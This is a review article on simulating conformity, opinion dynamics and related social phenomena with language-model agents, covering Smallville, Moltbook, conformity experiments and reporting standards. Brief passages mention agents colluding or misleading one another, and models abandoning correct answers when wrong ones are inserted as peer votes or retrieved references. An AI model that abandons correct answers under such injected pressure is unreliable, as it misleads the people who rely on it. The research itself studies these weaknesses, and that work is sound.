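# Simulating social behaviour with language-model agents: conformity, opinion dynamics, misinformation, trust and cooperation

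## What a simulation with language-model agents is

A simulation with language-model agents is a computer model of a group in which each member is a program, called an agent, that repeatedly prompts a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) for what to say or do and carries out the answer. Since 2023 researchers have put such agents together in pairs, in discussion groups and on imitation social media platforms to see whether the agents fall in with a majority, split into opposed camps, pass on false stories, trust strangers with money or cooperate when it leaves them worse off. Psychologists, sociologists and economists first studied these behaviours in people.

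### From written rules to language models

The method grew out of agent-based modelling, a much older kind of simulation in which many agents follow rules and group patterns arise from their interaction. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes three components: the agents, the environment in which they act, and the mechanisms through which the agents affect one another.

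The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a classical example in 1978. A hundred people stand in a square where a riot may break out. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before this person joins in. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter starts, nobody follows, and the riot ends with one participant. Anyone who reads the rules can see exactly why changing one person's threshold has this effect.

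A language model can take the place of the threshold rule. The program sends the model a text such as "You are a 34-year-old teacher, you are standing in a square, and twelve people near you have begun breaking windows. What do you do?" The modeller no longer has to foresee every situation and write an if-then rule for it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes this difference as plain-language roles, personalities, motives and memories replacing explicit rules. Agents can also argue with one another in words, unlike agents that only follow a threshold. But *Too Human to Model* (2025) points out that these simulations lose the clarity and traceability of rule-based models. If the simulated riot fizzles out, the modeller can't trace the outcome to a threshold. The cause may be the persona, the wording of the question, the model's training or chance, and only further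 runs can separate these.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for the field with a small experiment. It placed 25 agents in Smallville, a cartoon town like the one in the game The Sims, and used ChatGPT to produce their behaviour. One paragraph of text described each agent's occupation and relationships. The program logged each agent's experiences in ordinary sentences, retrieved the relevant ones when needed, summarised them into general conclusions and planned the agent's day. The researchers then told one agent that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed the invitation on, made new acquaintances, asked each other to the party and turned up together at the right time. The study judged the agents on whether their behaviour was believable, which is a much weaker standard than agreement with data about real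 people. The most common failures were that the program did not retrieve the right memories, that the model made up details, and that the agents had ChatGPT's stiff, formal manner.

A broad survey, *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024), sorts simulations with language-model agents into three kinds. Individual simulation imitates one person or one demographic group. In scenario simulation, a few agents work on a task such as writing software. In society simulation, many agents interact and researchers watch what happens to the group. Studies of conformity, opinion, misinformation, trust and cooperation are mostly society simulations, though some use only two agents. Simulated populations grew quickly, with 10,000 agents in the simulator AgentSociety and one million in OASIS. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google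 Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for the first three months of that year. The true number of simulations is lower, because such a search also catches papers that merely mention the subject.

### One round, step by step

Whatever the size, most simulations run the same loop. A convenient example is the naming game, a coordination task that Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues ran with language models in 2025. Twenty-four agents meet in pairs. Each picks one of two letters without seeing the other's pick; if the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, a proposed standard for documenting such studies, took this game apart to find every decision that somebody rebuilding it would have to make. A round goes like this:

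1. The program assembles a prompt. It joins the fixed instructions (rules, payoffs, the form the answer should take), the persona if there is one, the agent's memory, and whatever the agent can see at that moment. In the naming game the memory holds the last five encounters. The instructions also cast the model as an outside observer who predicts what "Player 1" will choose.
2. The program sends the prompt to the language model. The model picks its words partly at random, to a degree that a setting known as temperature controls, so the same prompt can bring back different answers.
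3. A piece of code, the parser, turns the returned text into an action, here by finding the letter in it. If it finds none, the program has to ask again, choose at random or skip the turn.
4. The program works out the consequences and updates the memories. Each player's record gains the two letters and the payoff, and the oldest encounter drops out.
5. The program chooses who acts next. It may draw two agents at random or pair off the whole population at once.

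A round is one pass through these steps for the whole population, or for whichever agents the schedule picks. A run is one execution of the simulation from start to end. Chance affects a run at several points, so researchers need many runs before they can rely much on a pattern.

The last step is more involved on a simulated social network. In the simulator of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, each agent has its own fixed probability of acting, and the program uses these probabilities to draw ten agents at each time step. Nine only read a recent thread in which somebody they follow took part. The tenth writes, starting a new thread one time in three and otherwise replying to an existing one. A run lasts 2,500 time steps, which for 1,024 agents corresponds to about 75 hours of real social media activity, and the program surveys the agents' opinions every 250 time steps.

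Small implementation details can decide a simulation's result. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran it 20 times in each of eight versions. In the baseline, the population settled on the letter M in 35% of runs. Six versions changed details such as the format of the memory, the order of its entries or the pairing scheme, and ended between 30% and 55%. With so few runs, chance alone can explain that spread. The remaining version addressed the model as the player and dropped the outside observer. All 20 runs then settled on M, about three times faster. This shows that a reader who overlooks one sentence of a paper can end up building a different experiment. It does not show that the original finding was fragile, because the rebuild used a different model and different settings.

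A review of 28 published simulations found that none fully specified how it built its main prompt and parsed the replies, and 93% did not report how often parsing failed. Only one person classified the papers, so the percentages are rough.

### The features that differ from study to study

The underlying model is the language model that produces an agent's behaviour, such as GPT-5.2 or Llama 3.1. Many simulations use one model for every agent, so a town of a thousand residents can be the same model prompted with a thousand different descriptions.

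An agent's memory is the information about earlier rounds that the program puts in its prompt. A language model carries nothing over from one query to the next, so the simulation's designer decides what each agent remembers. An agent with no memory responds to every round as if it were the first. Memory of the last round is enough for an agent to reciprocate a partner's latest move. A fixed window holds the most recent few rounds, such as the last five encounters in the naming game. Full history keeps everything, but the prompt grows until it becomes expensive or hits the model's length limit. A summary, written by a language model, compresses the past into a few sentences but can lose or distort details. Larger simulators often keep a long log and search it, as Smallville did with a formula that scores each entry.

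Researchers give an agent a personality through its persona, the text that tells it who it is. Some studies give no persona, so the agent behaves as the model does by default. A demographic persona lists facts such as age, sex, occupation and party. Other personas score the agent on psychological traits, commonly the Big Five of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A persona can also state the agent's starting opinion on the topic under discussion. Mou and colleagues note that samples of a character's dialogue can convey personality without describing it. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues trained 25 variants of each of four models on the posts of 25 clusters of real social media users, partly because of evidence that demographic descriptions push models towards stereotypes.

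The social network is the pattern of links that determines which agents see or meet which others. The simplest network is a pair. In a whole group, every agent sees every other. In a fixed graph, each agent keeps the same neighbours throughout the run. The graph may be random, or it may be scale-free, with a few accounts that have very many followers. The researcher can also build in homophily, the tendency of similar agents to be linked. In a changing graph, agents make and break links during the run, for example by following and unfollowing. In a feed, a ranking algorithm selects what each agent reads, as on most real platforms.

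These features recur across five families of phenomena:

- Conformity is changing one's answer to match the answers that others have reportedly given.
- Opinion dynamics is the way opinions in a group change over time as its members influence one another, and it includes polarization, the movement of opinions into opposed camps.
- Misinformation is false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows it, and the simulations follow how such claims travel and who comes to accept them.
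- Trust is the willingness to put something at risk on another's good conduct, which researchers usually measure with the trust game, where one player risks money that the other may or may not partly return.
- Cooperation is choosing what favours the group in a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

### Stand-ins for people, or a population of their own

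Researchers run these simulations for two different reasons and do not always say which. One is to use the agents as stand-ins for people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) deals only with this use, in which the researcher interprets the outcome for the group as a whole. Simulation is appealing because experiments on real populations are slow and costly, and some are unethical, such as releasing a false vaccine rumour into a real town to see how far it spreads. But the conclusions are about people, so they need checking against people, and any doubt about how realistic the agents are weakens those conclusions.

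The other use is to study the agents themselves. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) asks what social tendencies different language models have when private and collective interests conflict. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that the behaviour of interacting agents deserves study whether or not it resembles human behaviour, since agents that trade, negotiate and post may collude or mislead one another in ways that tests of a single agent miss. In this use, a difference from human behaviour is a finding rather than a defect. The same experiment can serve either purpose. If an agent abandons a correct answer because five others gave a wrong one, the result is evidence about human conformity only if people do the same under the same conditions. Whether or not they do, it is a reason for caution about letting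 a group of AI agents decide by vote.

Under Lee and colleagues' strict definition, members of a real agent society must pursue their own, possibly conflicting, objectives, live under shared rules and make their own decisions. There must also be enough of them, in contact for long enough, to produce patterns that no individual explains. No existing system meets all these conditions. Smallville had too few residents, and they were too like-minded. AgentSociety had enough agents, but their goals were cooperative and its designers had fixed the rules. What counts as a society is partly a matter of definition, though. Two agents playing a trust game are not a society, but the game still provides evidence of how one model treats another.

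Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that admits only AI agents as members, is the hardest case for this distinction. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. The site advertised more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only 184,909 ever posted or commented, and the security firm Wiz traced the registrations to about 17,000 human operators. Weekly activity peaked near 124,000 agents at launch and has since fallen more than tenfold.

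Moltbook has all the parts of a simulation but no experimenter. According to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), human owners write the files that set an agent's personality, posting schedule and memory. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes most of these agents as personal assistants and coding tools that post on the side. Nobody set them up to represent a human population, so Moltbook is a poor stand-in for one.

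Moltbook looks better suited to studying agents themselves, provided that the agents are really the ones acting. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes they are and describes a site without human users in the loop. Li (2026) tested this assumption in *The Moltbook Illusion*. The software behind the agents wakes them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at even intervals, and human intervention should make the intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous (a ratio under 0.5), 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence (over 1.0), and the rest fell between. The site's viral stories included agents founding a religion and declaring war on humanity. Li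 traced six viral stories, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

Uneven timing can have other causes, such as an unreliable server, and Li separately checked the content of posts and found no association with timing. Better evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, against 36.9% overall. De Marzo and colleagues grant that nobody can verify the agents' autonomy, but they think there was far too much activity for humans to have directed each exchange. Both views can be right, since an owner may prompt a few conspicuous posts and leave thousands of comments to the schedule.

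*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises a different doubt, whether the posting is social or an "as-if performance". Some of the statistics resemble those of human platforms. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract almost none, and new comments arrive at a rate that falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter. Because Moltbook copies Reddit's layout and ranks posts by votes, some of this similarity may come from the site's design rather than its members. Upvotes follow a different pattern, however. A discussion ten times as long has about ten times the upvotes on Reddit but about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested and ruled out four explanations for this difference, including that votes stop arriving before comments do and that votes depend on the author's standing.

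## The studies side by side: phenomena, models and design features

Published simulations differ in many ways at once, so two of them can reach opposite results without contradicting each other. If agents agree in one study and split into camps in another, the cause could be the topic, the underlying model, the number of agents, what they remember or which other agents they interact with. Comparing the designs feature by feature shows which of these causes researchers have been able to test.

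Seven studies of conformity, shared conventions and opinion change can be compared side by side because in all of them an agent responds to what others have answered or said. They are a selection, so counts drawn from them do not describe the whole field. Simulations of misinformation, trust and cooperation are harder to compare directly because they add other elements, such as a false story to pass on or money at stake.

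Three of the seven studies concern conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had a language model answer reasoning questions after six other participants had answered. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) used seven other participants and varied whether these belonged to the model's own group. In *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025) let agents debate a policy question on a simulated online forum. The study of shared conventions, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), uses a language-model version of the naming game.

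The other three studies deal with opinions. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), agents tweet about claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a hoax. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), agents discuss party allegiance, gun control and abortion. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for groups whose members mostly hear views like their own.

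### Coding rules

The studies describe themselves in different vocabularies, so the comparison needs rules that apply to all of them:

- A study counts as interactive if at least two agents run on a language model and can react to what the others produce. If a single model reacts to answers that the researchers wrote in advance, the study belongs in a separate block.
- The underlying models leave out any model that does only clerical work, such as the one Chuang and colleagues used to turn written opinions into numbers.
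- Memory counts however little of the earlier rounds an agent sees.
- An agent has a personality if its prompt describes more than its opinion or the name of its group.
- A network has to restrict who can meet whom. Random pairing and open discussion do not.
- A study uses human data if the researchers set the simulation's outcome against measurements of people.

The last rule is stricter than common practice. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) classifies validation by whether it draws on the outside world or only on the model's own workings, and by whether it rests on judgement or data. Only validation against outside data satisfies the rule, so it is not enough that someone judges the agents believable or that the results agree with an older mathematical model.

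| Study | Phenomenon | Underlying models | Agents | Memory | Personality | Network | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interacting agents* | | | | | | | |
| Chuang and colleagues, 2023 | Opinion change | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B as checks | 10; 20 in a check | Full history or running summary | Demographic persona | None; random pairs | No |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Polarization, echo chambers | GPT-4o-mini | 50 | Summary of the day and of the past | Demographics and Big Five traits | Fixed: small-world, scale-free or random | No |
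| Ashery and colleagues, 2025 | Shared conventions | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24; up to 200 in checks | Last five encounters | None | None; random pairs | No |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Conformity, polarization | 12, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 5 or 6 | Whole discussion thread | Demographics and style of speech | None; all see all posts | No |
| Piao and colleagues, 2025 | Polarization | ChatGPT; ChatGLM, Llama 3 and others as checks | Thousands | Earlier interactions | None; starting opinion only | Small-world at first, then agents choose | Balance of left and right |
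| *One model, scripted peers* | | | | | | | |
| Weng and colleagues, 2025 | Conformity | 11, from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families | 1, with 6 scripted | Earlier rounds in two of five set-ups | None, except as a remedy | None | No |
| Soffer and colleagues, 2026 | Conformity | 12, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families | 1, with 7 scripted | None | None; one-sentence group label | None | Published conformity rates |

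A small-world network consists of tight clusters joined by a few shortcuts, so any two agents are only a few links apart. The entry for Lin and colleagues is "5 or 6" because the paper describes five agents but uses six in its calculations.

The network entry for Chuang and colleagues was the hardest to decide, because their title includes the word "networks" and they describe agents as tweeting within their connections. The table lists the study as having no network because the program draws one writer and one reader at random from all ten agents at each step, so no agent has lasting neighbours. Wang and colleagues also listed it among earlier simulations without a graph. If any set of communicating agents counted as a network, both this study and the naming game would have one.

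### One model among scripted peers

The interaction rule excludes two of the three conformity studies from the main block. Both follow Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which one real participant judged the length of lines after several actors had announced the same wrong answer. In the language-model version, text replaces the actors. Soffer and colleagues' prompt shows a question, then "Participant 1: C", "Participant 2: C" and so on, and asks the model for its own answer.

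Other studies use the same design. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the lines with a sentence that has a word missing. The word the model would most often choose on its own replaces the matching line, and the other participants' choices appear in the prompt. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares peers who are all correct, all wrong or divided, and labels some of them as authorities.

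Scripted peers let researchers present every model with the same wrong answer from the same number of participants, which is impossible when the peers are live and may change their answers. Soffer and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each question has one correct answer and each peer has one vote, so there is nothing to negotiate. They also acknowledge that agents working together in practice have open-ended tasks and peers that respond to them. These experiments therefore measure how one model responds to a report of group opinion. They don't test whether a group of such models would drift into error together, because then the first wrong answer would have to come from one of the models.

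### Which features occur together

Memory is the most common feature. All five interactive studies have it, and so do the two set-ups of Weng and colleagues in which the peers first build a record of being right or wrong. It ranges from five encounters in the naming game to a whole thread in Lin and colleagues' forum. Three studies varied memory. Chuang and colleagues ran the same discussions with a full history and with a running summary, Ashery and colleagues tried other window lengths, and Weng and colleagues varied the number of earlier rounds from one to five. Long-term memory is rarer in simulations of single people. Of the 50 that Mou and colleagues tabulate, 39 have only short-term memory, meaning the current dialogue and its immediate context.

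Three of the seven studies give agents a personality, but none compares groups with different mixes of personality. Wang and colleagues assigned each agent the positive or negative version of each Big Five trait with equal odds. Every run therefore has roughly the same mix, so the results can't show whether fifty agreeable agents would have polarized less than fifty disagreeable ones. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in opinion studies, with traits added as background detail to tell agents apart. Some researchers have varied a narrower tendency, the bias against contrary information. Chuang and colleagues told agents to discount such information weakly, strongly or not at all, and Piao and colleagues gave a bias of this kind to a growing share of the population.

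Networks are less common, appearing only in the studies by Piao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Only Wang and colleagues combine a network with memory and personality. Using all three together makes it harder to trace a result to one feature, though Wang and colleagues do run the same agents on three kinds of graph. When Piao and colleagues replaced the network their agents had built with a random or fixed one, one camp came to dominate, which suggests that leaving out the network can change the result as well as simplify the model.

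No conformity study in the table gives its agents neighbours, although people usually feel group pressure from those around them rather than from everybody. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) partly fills this gap by varying who sees whose answers. In one case, seven agents each give a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence level and a one-line reason, then revise them over three further rounds.

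Group size differs widely between the seven studies, but only Ashery and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues varied it within a study, and Chuang and colleagues only doubled it. These differences weaken comparisons across the table. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that the number of interacting agents can magnify a model's bias, create a new one or reverse its preference, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the group. If that holds generally, a result from ten agents is weak evidence of how a thousand would behave, even with the same model and prompt.

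The studies also differ in the amount of contact, which the columns do not show. Chuang and colleagues run 100 steps, in which each of ten agents reads about ten tweets, one at a time. In Lin and colleagues' forum, each agent posts five times and can read everything. Wang and colleagues simulate 30 days, and Soffer and colleagues' model replies once. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, treat this kind of timing as a separate component, alongside the environment, the agents and the evaluation. They argue that researchers should be able to change one component while holding the others fixed, but almost everything differs at once across these seven studies.

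### The same word for different measurements

Even studies with the same entry in the phenomenon column can measure it differently. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly by itself. After seeing a unanimous wrong majority, it keeps 80 of its answers, switches to the majority's answer on 12 and gives a different wrong answer on 8. Weng and colleagues count every correct answer that became wrong, so their conformity rate is 20%. Soffer and colleagues count only the answers that match the majority, which gives 12%. The second definition is closer to the everyday meaning of conformity because it excludes the 8 other wrong answers, which may just be mistakes caused by the longer prompt.

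Lin and colleagues define "conformity rate" differently again. Their agents hold opinions, which have no correct answer, and the rate is the number of shifts towards the majority divided by all the chances to shift. With six agents and four chances each, three such shifts out of 24 chances give a rate of 12.5%. An agent that already agrees with the majority still adds to the total number of chances, which lowers the rate in a like-minded group. A conformity rate of 15% on the forum therefore doesn't mean the same thing as one of 15% in a quiz.

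Polarization is even harder to compare across studies, because two of the measures can disagree about the same group. Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both score opinions from −2, strongly opposed, to +2, strongly in favour. Wang and colleagues define polarization as the variance of these scores, while Lin and colleagues use the average distance from neutral, ignoring direction. If ten agents all strongly favour a proposal, the variance is 0 and the average distance is 2, its maximum. If five strongly favour it and five strongly oppose it, the variance is 4 but the average distance is still 2.

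Lin and colleagues use "polarization" as social psychologists use "group polarization", to mean that discussion makes a group more extreme in either direction. They report the split into opposed camps as fragmentation, which is 0 for the unanimous group and 1 for the divided one. Their fragmentation index is therefore the figure to compare with Wang and colleagues' for polarization in the sense of opposed camps.

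### Human data and the age of the models

Two of the seven studies compare their outcomes with measurements of people, and neither collected those measurements itself. Soffer and colleagues use a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and others, in which 32% of responses conformed to an obviously wrong answer when there were no group labels, 58% when the answer came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group. The direction of the effect can be compared with the models' results, but its size is much less comparable because only one of the models' nine tasks was a text version of Asch's lines. The others were knowledge and reasoning questions, whose answers are not obvious in the same way.

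Piao and colleagues compare the relative strength of their simulated left and right camps with real political opinion. Their first simulation leaned too far left. The camps became balanced after the researchers made agents check their statements against their assigned opinions and rewrite the inconsistent ones. This correction is reasonable, but a match that appears only after a correction is weaker evidence than one present from the start. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025), whose study is not in the table, let agents change both their opinions and their links in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, and used Twitter data as the benchmark.

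The models tested are old by the field's standards. Chuang and colleagues' main results come from GPT-3.5, and the newest models in the table, Gemma 3 and QwQ-32B, date from March 2025. Soffer and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested only models released between April 2024 and March 2025. Among the scripted-peer studies, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* is more current and includes an example from gpt-6-luna.

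A model's age matters most where newer models work differently. When Soffer and colleagues asked their 12 models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell by half, and many recent models reason by default. But all 12 have downloadable weights, so another laboratory can run exactly the same models years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model that it serves over the internet. Researchers therefore have to trade off how current their results are against how repeatable they are.

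### Whether another researcher could rebuild the simulation

A comparison like this depends on what each paper reports. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations to see how fully they were documented, and proposed a reporting standard to cover the missing information. The standard extends ODD, a template that modellers have used since 2006 to describe agent-based models. The core of an ODD description is a list of the rules or equations that agents follow, which agents that run on language models don't have.

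ODD+LLM keeps the old template and adds five blocks. One documents the agent's memory and possible actions, and another its persona, including the exact wording. A third records each model's version and settings. The fourth replaces the missing rules with a description of each kind of call to a language model, from the prompt's contents to the handling of replies that make no sense. The last covers validation, such as the number of runs and any human baseline. A simple two-player game with one kind of call needs only one call record. An elaborate simulator that calls a model for acting, reflecting and summarising needs full documentation of the main call and a list of the others.

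Downes and colleagues began with 48 papers from 2023 to 2026 and kept those in which an agent acts repeatedly, carries something over from one step to the next and deals with at least one other party. Their rule is looser than the table's because the other party may be scripted, but stricter because it requires repeated action, which would exclude Soffer and colleagues' single-round tests. For each item, they asked whether a reader could determine it from the paper and its linked materials alone, without guessing. An item scored 2 if the description fully specified it, 1 if it did so partly and 0 if it did not specify it at all. "Agents have a memory module" scores 1 because it doesn't specify what enters the memory or how it reaches the prompt.

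The reviewed papers described the general architecture fairly well, earning 76% of the possible points on the items about the system as a whole. They described the construction of prompts and the handling of replies poorly. Of 306 scores on these items, 236 were below 2, the score for a full description. These make up the 77% that the paper reports as undetermined. Adding up the item scores shows that 133 of the 306 (43%) were blanks and 103 (34%) were partial descriptions. The blanks were concentrated in the items on handling replies. No paper fully described what the program does when a reply is unusable, and 23 of the 27 papers to which the question applied did not mention whether the program tries again.

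Averaging the scores for the main model call within each kind of simulation shows where the gaps are largest:

| Kind of simulation | Papers | Average score, out of 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choices, such as repeated games | 5 | 1.15 | 0.64–1.73 |
| Economies and markets | 4 | 1.09 | 1.00–1.21 |
| Policy tests | 4 | 0.98 | 0.56–1.13 |
| Norms and emergent behaviour | 3 | 0.81 | 0.53–1.00 |
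| Opinion dynamics | 5 | 0.77 | 0.36–1.23 |
| Agents with elaborate inner workings | 3 | 0.71 | 0.33–1.07 |
| Large platforms | 4 | 0.59 | 0.12–1.07 |

The best-documented paper had language models play repeated games and left 10 choices open. OASIS, the simulator with a million agents, has the worst score. Among the studies compared above, Chuang and colleagues score 1.23, Ashery and colleagues and Piao and colleagues 0.64 each, and Wang and colleagues 0.55. Complexity explains part of the pattern, since a game with two options has less to describe than an imitation of a social media site. The pattern is still awkward because the large, elaborate simulations look most like society. The nine papers that draw conclusions for policy average 0.72 and the eleven that claim to explain a mechanism average 1.00, but these groups are too small to read much into the difference.

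Undescribed choices do not always affect the results. When Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game, most of their changes had no detectable effect, and under 1% of calls returned replies that the program couldn't parse. But in a 2026 audit that they cite, Ye, Cao and colleagues found that presenting the same persona as prose, a bullet list or a table moved one model's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another's by about one point. The 77% therefore measures how much a second researcher would have to guess, and the papers don't show which guesses would change the result. Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who receive a form completed to their proposed standard rebuild a simulation more accurately than people who receive only the paper.

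## Conformity and shared conventions

A group of agents can reach agreement through conformity or by forming a shared convention. An agent conforms when it gives up its own answer to match an existing majority. A shared convention forms when a group with no initial majority settles on one of several equally good options, as societies have settled on handshakes or bows. Researchers usually script the majority in conformity experiments and let it form in experiments on conventions.

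### Asch's lines

Asch asked each participant which of three lines matched a target line, after seven to nine actors had answered aloud. When the actors all named the same wrong line, participants went along with them about 32% of the time, even though the right answer was obvious. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's answers as evidence of what is correct. Under normative influence, a person goes along to be accepted by the group, possibly while still sure that the group is wrong. Asch's participants conformed more when the lines were closer in length and so harder to judge. This fits informational influence, even though the task looks like a case of normative influence because anyone could see the right line.

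A language model that answers one question has no reputation in the group to protect, so the natural explanation for its conformity seems to be informational: it treats the others' answers as evidence. The experiments mostly support this explanation, though some results are hard to reconcile with it.

Conformity also differs from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Sycophancy plausibly arises because developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Soffer and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain conformity to peers, because training doesn't reward a model for a peer's approval. A model trained to please people should also follow human majorities most closely, but in their experiments AI majorities had more influence. The two tendencies are still hard to separate completely, because the peers' answers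 reach the model inside the user's message.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues first put each question to a model alone and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked the same question in a fresh conversation, below the answers of seven "participants" who all gave the same wrong letter without giving a reason. They tested 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that ranged from a text version of Asch's line test, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs, to school science and logic puzzles.

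On average the models switched to the peers' wrong answer on 13.3% of the questions. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so on 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each peer's answer with a group. The groups were AI assistants and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, or an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green. Averaged over these divisions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other group. These effects are in the same direction as those in the human experiment by Abrams and others, but much smaller. The evidence for the rise is also weaker than for the fall, because the rise was not statistically significant when the groups were model families.

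The arbitrary colours reduced conformity the most, to 4.2%. This is hard to explain on a purely informational account, since a randomly assigned colour is no evidence about whether a peer is right. Soffer and colleagues suspect that the models learned to favour in-groups from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. The human majority was the one out-group that models still followed about as often as the unlabelled baseline, on 11.8% of questions, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Training to take human input seriously might explain this, but a simpler explanation is that models may already assume that unlabelled "participants" are people.

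Soffer and colleagues also repeated Asch's variation with an ally, by having one of the seven peers give the correct answer.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| From the model's group, with reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| From the other group, with reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

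Without any labels, adding one ally barely changed conformity, which was 14.1% with the ally and 13.3% without. A fall in the same proportion as Asch's would have reduced it to about 2%. The effect varied with model size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with an ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, while five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models abandoned the wrong answer only as the allies approached a majority of the seven, which looks more like counting votes than a response to no longer being alone.

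When agents were labelled by group, a correct answer from an outsider raised the model's conformity to its own group's wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. The effect was larger when the label was a safety credential. Conformity was 23.5% when the model and the wrong majority were both "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", and adding one correct peer without the credential raised it to 35.8%. In a system that mixes agents from several companies, the agent that spots the error may well be the one that the others treat as an outsider.

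Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved the unlabelled rate, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and shrank most of the differences between groups until they were no longer significant. The clearest remaining effect was that an ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to a wrong majority of outsiders. However, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that reasoning also makes models less likely to accept a correct majority, so some of the gain may come from a general tendency not to change their answers.

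Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, much as Asch's participants conformed more when the task was harder. Models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone conformed on 10.4% of those they had solved, well under Asch's 32%. The comparison with humans is rough, because Asch's participants could check the answer by looking, and a model recalling a fact about chemistry can't.

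### The same answer with no peers

All of this assumes that the peers cause the change. But a prompt that lists seven peers also repeats the wrong answer seven times, and the repetition alone might cause it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing the peers from the prompt and keeping the wrong answer.

The six models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from seven sets. The program recorded a model's first answer, left it in the conversation, inserted a block of text and asked the question again. In the main condition, the block was six copies of the line "The answer is X", where X was a wrong option, with no source named. The measure was the share of initially correct answers that the model changed.

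| Inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Only a request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people, in casual wording | 66.8% |
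| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The same answer as a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

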